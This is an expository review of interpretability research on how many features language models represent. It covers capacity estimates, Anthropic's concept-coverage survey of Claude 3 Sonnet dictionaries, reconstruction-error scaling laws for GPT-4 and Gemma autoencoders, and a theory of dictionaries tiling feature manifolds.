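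In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that such measurements understate what models can hold. They trained one-layer transformers on between 45 and 49,920 random facts, training for much longer and searching more thoroughly for good settings. The smallest width at which a model memorized every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of parameters, excluding the embedding table (which holds a vector for each entity and relation), grew as the square of that logarithm.

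The counting argument still applies. Random facts can't be compressed, so a few thousand weights of limited precision can't store an exponentially growing number of them. In these experiments the embedding table grew with the number of facts, and much of the information must have been in that table. But the result shows that width alone doesn't reliably indicate how much information a network stores.

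### Estimates for a model with 70 billion parameters

After Anthropic published its report on dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, forum participants tried to estimate how many features such a model might have. One guessed that Sonnet was about the size of Llama-2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. The first three rows of the table come from that discussion. The last row uses the measured capacity of 2 bits per parameter instead of the forum's guess that the model has memorized 6 billion bits.

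| Calculation | Number of features | Assumed cost of one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Width squared | 67 million | One weight in an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix |
| Parameters divided by width | 8.5 million | 8,192 weights |
| 6 billion bits divided by 12 | 500 million | 12 bits of memorized information |
| 140 billion bits divided by 12 | 12 billion | 12 bits of total capacity |

The figure of 67 million comes from taking the informal d² estimate literally, with a constant of exactly 1 and no logarithmic factor. It covers the features available at one layer, so it would be the same for 10-layer and 100-layer models of the same width.

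The figure of 8.5 million assumes that a dictionary needs about as many parameters as the model it describes. Each latent has a direction made of 8,192 numbers, so 70 billion parameters are enough for 8.5 million latents. Counting the encoder's weights doubles the parameters per latent and lowers the figure to 4.3 million. This is a reasonable way to choose a dictionary's size, but it doesn't limit how many features the network can hold, because features in superposition share weights. In Adler and Shavit's counting argument, a feature requires tens of bits rather than thousands of weights.

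The two figures would agree only if the number of parameters equalled the cube of the width, which is 550 billion for a width of 8,192. The model has about an eighth that many parameters, so the second figure is about an eighth of the first. Doubling the number of layers at the same width would roughly double the second figure and leave the first unchanged. The gap comes entirely from these assumptions about what each feature requires, since neither calculation uses any measurement of features.

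The bit-based estimates depend just as heavily on a guess of 12 bits per feature. They also treat all memorized information as features, although a network could store a fact in the connections between features without giving it its own direction.

### How close trained dictionaries are to the limits

A network with finitely many parameters of finite precision can't use an unlimited number of independent features, because each one takes up some of its capacity. If dictionaries kept gaining latents far beyond that capacity, the extra latents would have to be something else, such as finer divisions of features already found, combinations that follow from a general rule (for example, all pairwise ANDs), or features that can be read out but that the network doesn't use.

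It is much less clear whether any existing dictionary is near the limit. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, which is half the square of the width and so the same order of magnitude as the d² estimate. But many of its latents may have been fragments of the same feature, as with base64, so the comparison doesn't show that half of the possible features had been found.

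Even this comparison is difficult for larger models, because Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI hasn't published that of GPT-4. If Sonnet resembled Llama-2 70B, the roughly 12 million alive latents that Templeton and colleagues found would exceed the lowest estimate in the table and be a thousandth of the highest.

The limits also describe what an architecture could compute with suitable parameters, while a trained language model computes one function. Adler and Shavit only sketch how their argument might extend to language models, by asking whether differently shuffled training texts would produce sufficiently different models. A trained model could have far fewer features than its capacity allows, either because fewer are needed to model its training data or because training didn't result in packing them efficiently.

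## Tests of which named concepts get a feature as dictionaries grow

Capacity limits don't show how many features a trained model actually uses. Another approach is to list things the model has learned about, such as cities or chemical elements, and check which ones have a latent in dictionaries of increasing size. Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

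### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, and its reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They tested for dead latents on 10 million tokens.

| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | Growth in alive latents per doubling of width |
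|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.6 times |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1.6 times |

The share of dead latents rose steeply, but the number of alive ones kept growing at a steady rate. *ELROND* (2026) reports something similar for much smaller dictionaries trained on an image generator. As their width rose from 2,048 to 65,536, the number of active latents rose from 1,497 to 9,228, a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 per doubling. The share of latents that were active fell from 73% to 14%, so most of the added ones were unused, but the number of active latents did not level off in either set of dictionaries.

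### Searching for a concept

To test whether a concept had a latent, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and found the five most active latents on the last token. They had Sonnet explain what each one fires on, and a human rater judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. A description of mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just met this standard, but "such as" Feynman did not.

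Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

For a more systematic test, the researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a single-word name with few other common meanings. The researchers estimated how often each concept occurs by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appeared frequently in this text almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. In all four categories, the larger dictionaries tended to cover rarer concepts.

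### The frequency threshold

Each dictionary had a threshold frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent. Templeton and colleagues found that this threshold was similar across the four categories and always slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The thresholds for the three dictionaries were therefore a little less than once in 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 12 million tokens. A city mentioned once in 5 million tokens would probably have a latent only in the largest dictionary.

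When the researchers rescaled each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the three curves approximately overlapped. They concluded that finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion alive latents, about 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had. This estimate is based on only three dictionaries for one layer of one model.

They speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law. If dictionaries pick up features roughly in order of frequency, then under Zipf's law the threshold should fall in inverse proportion to the number of alive latents, as it did. A thinner tail would make it fall faster. For α = 0.5, the 11-fold increase in alive latents between the smallest and largest dictionaries would have lowered the threshold about 38-fold. The overlap of the curves therefore suggests that α is close to 0 over this range,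 if the share of latents that are fragments or duplicates stayed about the same.

The count of alive latents is least certain for the largest dictionary, because its threshold is close to the limit of the test sample. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens and being counted as dead. Latents for a name usually fire on other text too, which reduces this error. Still, a longer sample would probably have raised the count and shifted the largest dictionary's curve relative to the others.

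The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues also predicts that common features come first, but it guarantees much less. It guarantees recovery of a feature only if the feature's frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all features ranked beyond the dictionary's width. With a heavy tail, that combined frequency is far greater than 1/N. Their simulations also recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, so the gap probably reflects a loose bound.

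### What the survey could miss

All four categories consist of concrete, named things, so they give little idea of how well the dictionaries cover grammar, steps in a calculation or abstract ideas such as sarcasm. They also omit the concepts of most interest for safety. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay published soon after the study, argues that researchers need to know whether a dictionary will contain a particular feature they care about. It compared Anthropic's published examples of safety-related latents and found counterparts in the largest dictionary for only 7 of 22 from the smallest. Those without a counterpart included latents for phishing attacks and betrayal. A commenter replied that the published lists were not exhaustive and was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would turn up more counterparts.

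The survey covered only unambiguous words, which avoided the problem of latents that fire for both senses of a word. Larger dictionaries may not solve this problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents on words with two senses. Across five layers of the model, 18% to 32% of the latents active for a word in the smaller dictionary fired for both senses without distinguishing them, compared with 22% to 33% in the larger one. Ambiguity also distorts the frequency estimates, since a search for "lead" counts every use of the verb as a mention of the metal.

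The survey can't separate a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data from its frequency in Sonnet's, because the two datasets were very similar. A rare element might lack a latent because Sonnet never learned a feature for it, or because the autoencoder saw too few examples. Autoencoders do seem to need enough examples of their own. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that dictionaries trained on a vision model's representations of bird photographs had no latent for purple underparts, and attributes this to how few of the photographs showed them. In the discussion below the essay on Anthropic's study, one participant reported that a dictionary trained only on chess data contained only chess latents, although the language model had also been given extra training on chess. A cleaner experiment proposed in the same discussion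 would keep the model fixed, train dictionaries on different mixtures of English and Arabic, and measure how much Arabic is needed for an Arabic latent to appear.

The search procedure can also overlook latents. As many as 300 may be active on a token, but the rater saw explanations of only the five most active. If a borough's latent ranked sixth, the borough counted as missing.

Conversely, a concept can pass the test even if its latent usually fails to fire. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson re-examined latents that the original study had highlighted, including ones for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. For each concept, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the relevance of 160,000 short passages. The highlighted latents did not fire on most of the passages where the concept was clearly present. For example, the brain science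 latent did not fire on a passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue. Other latents fired on some of the missed passages, including one that fired near the word "brain". The survey's 60% is therefore the share of boroughs with at least one specific latent, and that latent may fire on only some mentions of its borough.

### Rare features as dark matter

In the same issue of *Circuits Updates*, Olah used San Francisco's coffee shops to argue that there are at least a hundred times more features than the largest dictionary contained. The smallest dictionary had one latent for the city, and the largest had eleven. But Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, all correspondingly rarer in text. He put the largest dictionary's count at 13 million, so the total would be at least 1.3 billion.

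Olah made a similar argument about people. Claude could identify him, but the dictionary was a long way from having a latent for him. He also thought that models might have memorization features, which could be numerous and extremely rare. Such features could be the vast majority, though each would matter less because it seldom occurs. Olah called features too rare to extract the dark matter of neural networks. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves. He thought that reaching the rarest features depends on finding methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient.

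The figure of a hundred comes from the parts of a neighbourhood but is applied to the whole dictionary. Latents for punctuation or programming syntax may have far fewer related concepts missing from the dictionary. If only a tenth of the 13 million latents stood for things like neighbourhoods, each with a hundred missing parts, the total would be 143 million, 11 times the original number. But the dictionary also lacked some neighbourhoods entirely, so a factor of a hundred could be too low for San Francisco.

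A network the size of Llama-2 70B could hold 1.3 billion features. By Adler and Shavit's counting argument, that many independent features would need about 29 bits each, or 37 billion bits in total, which is roughly a quarter of what the network can store at 2 bits per parameter. But 1.3 billion is about 20 times the informal estimate of 67 million features for a single layer of that width, and Olah's starting figure of 13 million comes from a single layer.

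### Does everything a model knows have its own feature?

A model may not need a separate feature for every place it knows about. A grid of 100 streets and 100 avenues has 10,000 intersections, but a model with one feature for each street and avenue could represent any intersection by activating two of those 200 features. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. A thousand features, taken three at a time, give 166 million combinations, which is more than the number of coffee shops in the world.

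The London borough results don't show whether Sonnet has features for the 40% of boroughs missing from the dictionary or represents those boroughs through combinations of more general features.

A concept with no latent at one million often has one at 34 million, but this does not decide between these possibilities, because the L1 penalty favours merged latents, as in the "sidewalktree" example. If Sonnet represents the borough of Croydon with two general features, giving Croydon its own latent reduces the penalty whenever the text mentions it. The total reduction is larger for places that come up often, so an autoencoder with a limited number of latents would create merged latents for common places before rare ones. This could produce a frequency threshold much like the one Anthropic found, even if the model had no separate feature for any of these places.

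Comparing the directions of the latents is a better test. If a Croydon latent merely merges other features, its direction is a weighted sum of theirs and contains nothing specific to Croydon. Templeton and colleagues found that the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio point in similar directions to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues suggest that all three latents are mixtures containing a shared direction for the region. They expect the mixtures to separate in dictionaries with enough latents and a weaker sparsity penalty.

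They saw this happen in a dictionary for Google's embedding model Gemini Embedding 2, with latents for the first letters of words. The median cosine similarity between these latents, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. If the same thing happened with the San Francisco latents, researchers could see whether anything specific to Alcatraz remained once the shared direction was gone. They would also have to check that changing the remainder affects what the model says about Alcatraz.

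### Coverage tests on newer dictionaries

Nobody appears to have repeated Anthropic's survey on a newer language model. The closest later test is by Peng and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. They used labelled texts to check for three sets of concepts (the first letters of words, places and biological species), each with several levels from general to specific. For every concept, they picked the latent that matched it best on one part of the data and measured the match on the rest with the F1 score. This score is high only if the latent fires on most instances of the concept and on little else, so latents that stay silent on many instances would score low, whereas Anthropic's survey allowed them.

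On average, the match was best at width 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of all three sets. This agrees with the direction of Anthropic's result, but the test did not measure whether there is a frequency threshold, and Anthropic's dictionary had about 90 times as many live latents as the test's largest dictionary had in total. The number of latents active at once also rose with width, from 32 to 128. That may explain some of the improvement, because the match for words beginning with "a" got worse at middle widths, but not when the smaller dictionaries could use more latents at once.

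A wider dictionary also offers more candidates, so its best match can improve by chance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this effect for a model of satellite data. It counts the classes, out of 159, that at least one latent can predict moderately well. Widening an untrained dictionary of random directions from 64 to 1,024 latents raised its coverage eightfold. At equal size and sparsity, a trained dictionary covered 140 classes and a random one 120. Anthropic's survey is less exposed to this problem because the rater saw five explanations at every width, and a random direction is unlikely to get an explanation that names a particular borough. Peng and colleagues ruled out some chance matches by testing on separate data, but their larger dictionaries still had more latents to choose from.

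Dictionaries suitable for repeating Anthropic's survey are publicly available. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents at four depths in each model. It also provides transcoders, which predict the output of one of the network's processing steps from that step's input. The paper evaluates reconstruction, activation frequencies, automatic explanations and circuit tracing, but not which named concepts the dictionaries cover. It lists measuring how much dictionaries miss as an open problem. If Anthropic's rule holds for these models and nearly all the latents are alive, the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having a latent should fall from about once in 16,000 tokens in the smallest dictionaries to once in a million in the largest.

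## Reconstruction error as dictionaries grow, and the part that does not shrink

Reconstruction error can reveal gaps in a dictionary that a survey of named concepts misses, because a survey covers only the concepts somebody thought to look for. When a token activates a feature that the dictionary lacks, the reconstruction usually misses that feature's contribution and the error rises.

Researchers usually report a normalized error, which is the mean squared distance between activations and their reconstructions, divided by the same quantity for a model that always outputs the average activation. An error of 0.3 means the reconstructions explain 70% of the variance. To isolate the effect of dictionary size, researchers compare dictionaries with the same number of active latents per token.

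If a layer met Peng and colleagues' assumptions, and the dictionary could use enough latents at once, the lowest possible error would drop to zero when the dictionary's width reached the number of features, M. Early measurements showed no such point. Anthropic reported in its *Circuits Updates* of April 2024 that training loss fell consistently as dictionaries grew to several million latents.

### The GPT-4 dictionaries

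Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 and on smaller models with the same architecture. They trained the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead, leaving about 15 million alive, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents. One reason so few were dead is a loss term that applies to latents that haven't activated for 10 million tokens. This term therefore makes the dictionary less likely to keep latents for features that appear less than once in 10 million tokens.

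To see how much the unexplained part matters, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with this dictionary's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the increase in prediction error with the increase from setting the activations to zero. But zeroing these activations is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

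Larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error with 32 active latents, and their error also fell more slowly with width. This could mean that larger models have more features. It could also mean that more features are active on each token, so a limit of 32 latents leaves more of them out.

### The fitted scaling law

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalized error with a formula in the width N and the number of active latents k, where ln is the natural logarithm:

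L(N, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln N − 0.042 ln k ln N) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term depends on width and the second does not. For k = 32, ln k is 3.466. The exponent of N is then −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.163, and the formula becomes

L(N, 32) ≈ 1.49 N^−0.163 + 0.199.

| Width | Width-dependent term | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 |
| 1 million | 0.157 | 0.356 |
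| 16 million | 0.100 | 0.299 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.050 | 0.249 |

Halving the width-dependent term takes about 70 times as many latents, since 2^(1/0.163) is about 70. The values for 16 million and above are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their largest dictionary until its error stopped improving, so they left it out of the series of fully trained dictionaries.

Lowering the width-dependent term from 0.100 to 0.010 would take about 24 trillion latents. The most generous capacity estimate for Llama-2 70B implies that a network a hundred times its size would have room for about 1.2 trillion independent features. So unless GPT-4 is much larger than that, either the law stops holding well before 24 trillion latents or many of those latents would not be independent features.

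### Why some error might remain

The constant term is often called the irreducible loss. Gao and colleagues had not expected one, since unlimited width allows perfect reconstruction. The constant must therefore represent error that falls too slowly to notice over the widths they tested, rather than a minimum error for all dictionaries.

Unstructured noise would leave an error that shrinks very slowly as the dictionary grows. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions, the error fell roughly as N^−0.04, where N is the number of latents, compared with N^−0.26 for activations of the same dimension from the small language model GPT-2. At these rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for the GPT-2 activations and 34 million times as many for the Gaussian vectors. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain a spectrum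 of components, from highly structured ones to something close to noise.

Another possibility is that k is too small. If a token has 200 active features and the dictionary may use only 32 latents, the reconstruction will miss much of the activation even if the dictionary contains every feature. This effect is weak in the GPT-4 formula, where raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the constant only from 0.199 to 0.177.

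Evidence from another model suggests a stronger effect. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) fitted a similar law to dictionaries for a middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. It estimated that a dictionary with 32 active latents (k = 32) and unlimited width and data would explain 76.0% of the variance, leaving a floor of 0.24. Yet a dictionary of about 32,000 latents explained 76.3% when it could use about 100 at a time. That dictionary also had a different activation function, so k may not account for the whole difference. Still, the floor estimated at k = 32 doesn't apply to all dictionaries for that layer.

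The activations might also lie on curved surfaces, which linear combinations of a few directions fit poorly. If a dictionary can use only one latent at a time to cover a D-dimensional surface, halving the squared error takes roughly 2^(D/2) times as many latents, which is 2 times for D = 2 and 1,024 times for D = 20. A curved feature with many dimensions could therefore produce an apparent floor in the error even without noise.

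Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this idea on 844 dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They measured the activations' curvature and their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways they vary locally. Only 6 of the 68 layers had dictionaries of enough different widths to estimate a floor. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors, but the comparison covers only three layers per model.

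Zaher and colleagues also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. The dictionaries reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. On the curved surfaces, dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell with width, while curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, 4,096 latents. Zaher and colleagues argue that with small k, curvature leaves some error even with infinitely many latents. This conflicts with the fact that an infinitely wide dictionary can have a latent in every direction. In their conclusion, they claim only that greater width reduces this error slowly over the range that anyone can train, and that finding out whether it persists in real models would require testing more widths per layer.

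### Absent features, linear error and non-linear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vector e = x − x̂, the difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. They call this error dark matter, a term that Olah used for features too rare to extract. They looked for a fixed matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to e. They call Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the non-linear error.

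A small example shows why this split might separate missing features from other problems. Suppose x = 3w₁ + 2w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains only w₁. The error is 2w₂, the part of x along w₂, and one fixed matrix can extract that part from every activation. Now suppose the dictionary contains both directions, but its second latent fires only when the second feature's strength exceeds 1. The error is then zero when that feature is strong and equals the part of x along w₂ when it is weak, a pattern no fixed matrix can reproduce.

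Engels and colleagues applied the method to public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, and less for wider dictionaries. A similar linear prediction of the squared length of the error explained 70% to 95% of its variance. They summarize the first result by saying that about half of the error vector can be predicted this way. Shi and colleagues caution that the score averages over coordinates with different variances, so it isn't necessarily the share of the total error that B predicts.

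To estimate how much of the error comes from absent features, Engels and colleagues looked at how it changes with width. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the non-linear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided L0 stayed the same. They therefore attributed the part that shrinks to features that the smaller dictionaries lacked. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give the fitted total as

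0.186 + 2.708 N^−0.317.

At a width of 16,384, the total error is 0.311, of which 0.125 shrinks as the dictionary grows. Linear and non-linear error were about equal in a dictionary of this size, so the non-linear error is very roughly 0.16. That leaves about 0.03 of linear error that greater width would not remove. At a million latents, the shrinking part would be 0.033 of a total of 0.219, so on this account, finding all the missing features would remove less than a sixth of the remaining error.

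That conclusion depends on extending the curve beyond the data. If some features are so rare that the tested dictionaries made no measurable progress on them, their error would be counted as part of the constant, not as error from absent features. The non-linear error also fell somewhat with dictionary width in the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, although they had fewer dictionaries there.

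Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well, though less well when the sizes were further apart. This suggests that extra latents mostly help by reducing error modestly on many tokens. If the gain came mainly from a few newly discovered features, error would fall sharply on some tokens and barely change on the rest.

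### Where the non-linear error comes from

A dictionary seems able to learn less from the non-linear error than from the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each kind. The one for non-linear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are modest. The non-linear error still affected the model's predictions, and both kinds did so roughly in proportion to their size.

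Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder itself introduces most of the non-linear error by inaccurately estimating the directions and strengths of features it has already learned. To test their method, they treated a dictionary's reconstructions as real activations, which gave them data with known features and let them add controlled amounts of noise. Their estimate of the error introduced by the autoencoder correlated at 0.90 with the noise they added to its output. The method did not work as expected on data built from random directions, so its success may depend on the structure of the dictionary's latents.

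Choosing the active latents with a slower, more thorough search reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the non-linear part. A poor choice of latents is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the non-linear error, though the latents could still have the wrong directions. If the autoencoder introduces most of this error, the floor is better evidence about the extraction method than about how many features the network has.

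*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports results that fit this account. Its dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on clinical text, left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a smaller share of that error was linearly predictable. Training on one subject apparently let them learn features that the broader dictionaries had missed.

### Mistaking too little training for a floor

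A curve can also flatten because the wider dictionaries were trained too little. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of four widths on Llama-3.1 8B for different lengths of time. The table shows the best explained variance for each width in their shortest and longest runs.

| Width | 128 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 63.9% | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 66.1% | 68.1% |
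| 64,000 | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 67.3% | 72.0% |

Quadrupling the width from 32,000 to 128,000 adds only 1.2 percentage points in the short runs, but 3.9 points with ten times as much training. The short runs alone could therefore make the error look closer to its floor than it is.

Training an autoencoder repeatedly on a small set of activations could not make up for the set's lack of variety, because repetition does not add features missing from the set. The number of different activations needed to get close to the best result roughly doubled each time the autoencoder's width doubled.

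This problem may affect the Gemma results too. Zaher and colleagues note that the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries received less training relative to their size and are probably the furthest from fully trained. Longer training could therefore remove part of the 0.186 error that Engels and colleagues treat as permanent.

### Why a floor does not settle the number of features

Low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary has found a network's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three kinds of autoencoder each explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them found only 3 of the features. A fourth kind, TopK, found nearly all 3,200.

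Reconstruction error also weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of whether the network uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary with 593 latents for a direction that had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output had two latents for the same direction.

The GPT-4 law itself is compatible with either a finite or an unlimited number of features. Suppose that the whole width-dependent term comes from features the dictionary has not yet found, and that a dictionary of width N always contains the N most important ones. A power law of this kind can arise from the frequencies of features, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) derives. If the features never run out, those ranked beyond N contribute 1.49 N^−0.163 to the error. If they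 stop at rank M, the missing ones contribute only

1.49 N^−0.163 − 1.49 M^−0.163.

The second term doesn't depend on N, so a slightly higher floor would cancel it and leave the total error unchanged at every width below M. The table shows the floor needed for each number of features to match the GPT-4 formula at k = 32.

| Number of features | Error left after finding all of them |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.274 |
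| 1 billion | 0.250 |
| 1 trillion | 0.216 |
| Unlimited | 0.199 |

All four cases predict an error of 0.299 for a dictionary of 16 million latents, and no measurement at or below that width could distinguish them. They differ only once the width passes M, when the error would stop falling. Researchers would then have to rule out insufficient training as the cause of the plateau. The error might also keep falling past M if the additional latents could divide known features more finely.

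## What a power-law distribution of feature frequencies predicts

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath derive the power law in reconstruction error from a heavy-tailed, unlimited list of features. They also show how a dictionary could keep gaining live latents but few new features. Which of the two happens depends on two exponents, and nobody knows either well.

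### One latent for each feature

Suppose every feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and all feature directions are perpendicular. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs. One latent removes this error but adds a sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1, and a second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further. The first latent for feature i therefore reduces the average loss by (1 − λ)pᵢ, where pᵢ is the feature's frequency, so the best dictionary of N latents gives one to each of the N most common features. This agrees with the order of discovery in Anthropic's survey of named concepts.

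Michaud, Gorton and McGrath write D(N) for the number of features that have at least one latent in a dictionary of width N. In this simple case D(N) = N. If pᵢ ∝ i^-(1+α), with α above 0, the loss that further latents could still remove is proportional to

(N+1)^-(1+α) + (N+2)^-(1+α) + … ≈ N^-α/α.

Halving the share of feature occurrences that a dictionary misses takes 2^(1/α) times as many latents. The table shows this factor for several values of α, along with the share that a dictionary of the 16 million most common features would miss.

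| α | Growth in latents needed to halve the remaining loss | Occurrences missed by 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 20,000 times | 30% |
| 0.34 | 7.7 times | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 0.02% |
| 1 | 2 times | 0.000004% |

For every α in the table, each new latent captures a new feature, so the count never converges. In practice, the missing features hardly ever occur at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.07 it would take about 320 billion latents to halve what a dictionary of 16 million latents misses.

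Actual training can fall well short of D(N) = N, even when every feature is a single direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a second test with 3,200 artificial features, whose frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples down to 3 in a million. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. TopK autoencoders recovered 43% of the features, and three other kinds recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The 3,200 features shared only 100 dimensions, so their directions overlapped, which the simple model assumes doesn't happen.

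### Tiling a manifold

The count also changes if some features are manifolds, like the circle for times of the week. A dictionary can tile a manifold, covering it with many latents that each respond to a small part. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained L1-penalized ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe a circle, but the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after the circle had taken up dozens.

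Latents that tile a frequently occurring manifold are unavailable for rare features. To find the best division of latents between features, a feature with n latents is assumed to contribute a loss of n^-β each time it occurs. When β is small, each extra latent reduces the loss only slightly, but the loss keeps falling as many more are added. At β = 0.05, halving the loss on one manifold takes about a million times as many latents.

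The mathematics comes from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which uses it to describe how a neural network divides its capacity among different parts of its training data. In Brill's version, β is a constant divided by the manifold's dimension, so higher-dimensional manifolds have a smaller β.

The best dictionary minimizes the sum of pᵢnᵢ^-β over all features, where nᵢ is the number of latents for feature i and these numbers add up to N. At the minimum, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, because otherwise moving a latent would lower the loss. An extra latent for feature i is worth about βpᵢnᵢ^-(1+β). Setting this equal for all features gives

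nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^-γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

Common features get the most latents, and the number falls with rank until it reaches one. If this happens at rank D, then nᵢ = (D/i)^γ and

N = D^γ (1 + 2^-γ + 3^-γ + … + D^-γ).

There are two regimes, depending on whether the sum in brackets keeps growing.

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows roughly as D^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). The powers of D combine to give D ≈ N(β − α)/(1 + β). The number of features found is proportional to the number of latents, as it was without manifolds, though each feature gets several latents on average.

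If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. N is then proportional to D^γ, so D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)). Since this exponent is below 1, the share of latents that capture a new feature shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call this regime pathological. The table shows both cases for α = 0.5.

| β | Features found by 1 million latents | Features found by 100 million latents |
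|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260,000 | 25 million |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 300,000 |

A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath made only the most common feature a manifold and gave every other feature a single direction, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold.

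We can check this result by hand. The dictionary adds latents to the manifold until another would help no more than the first latent for the next undiscovered feature. With β = 0.1, this balance gives about 107,000 features for 1 million latents and 3.3 million for 100 million, so the share of latents that find a new feature drops from 11% to 3%.

The usual measurements would not reveal the problem. All 100 million latents could be alive, and the error would still fall as a power of N, with exponent β instead of α. The number of features found would not converge either, since it grows without limit in both regimes, but it would fall further and further behind the number of latents.

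### How many latents real manifolds absorb

To estimate β, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on hyperspheres, the higher-dimensional versions of a circle or the surface of a ball. On the higher-dimensional hyperspheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For dimensions 6 to 8, the slope of the loss gave a β of roughly 0.05, below most estimates of α.

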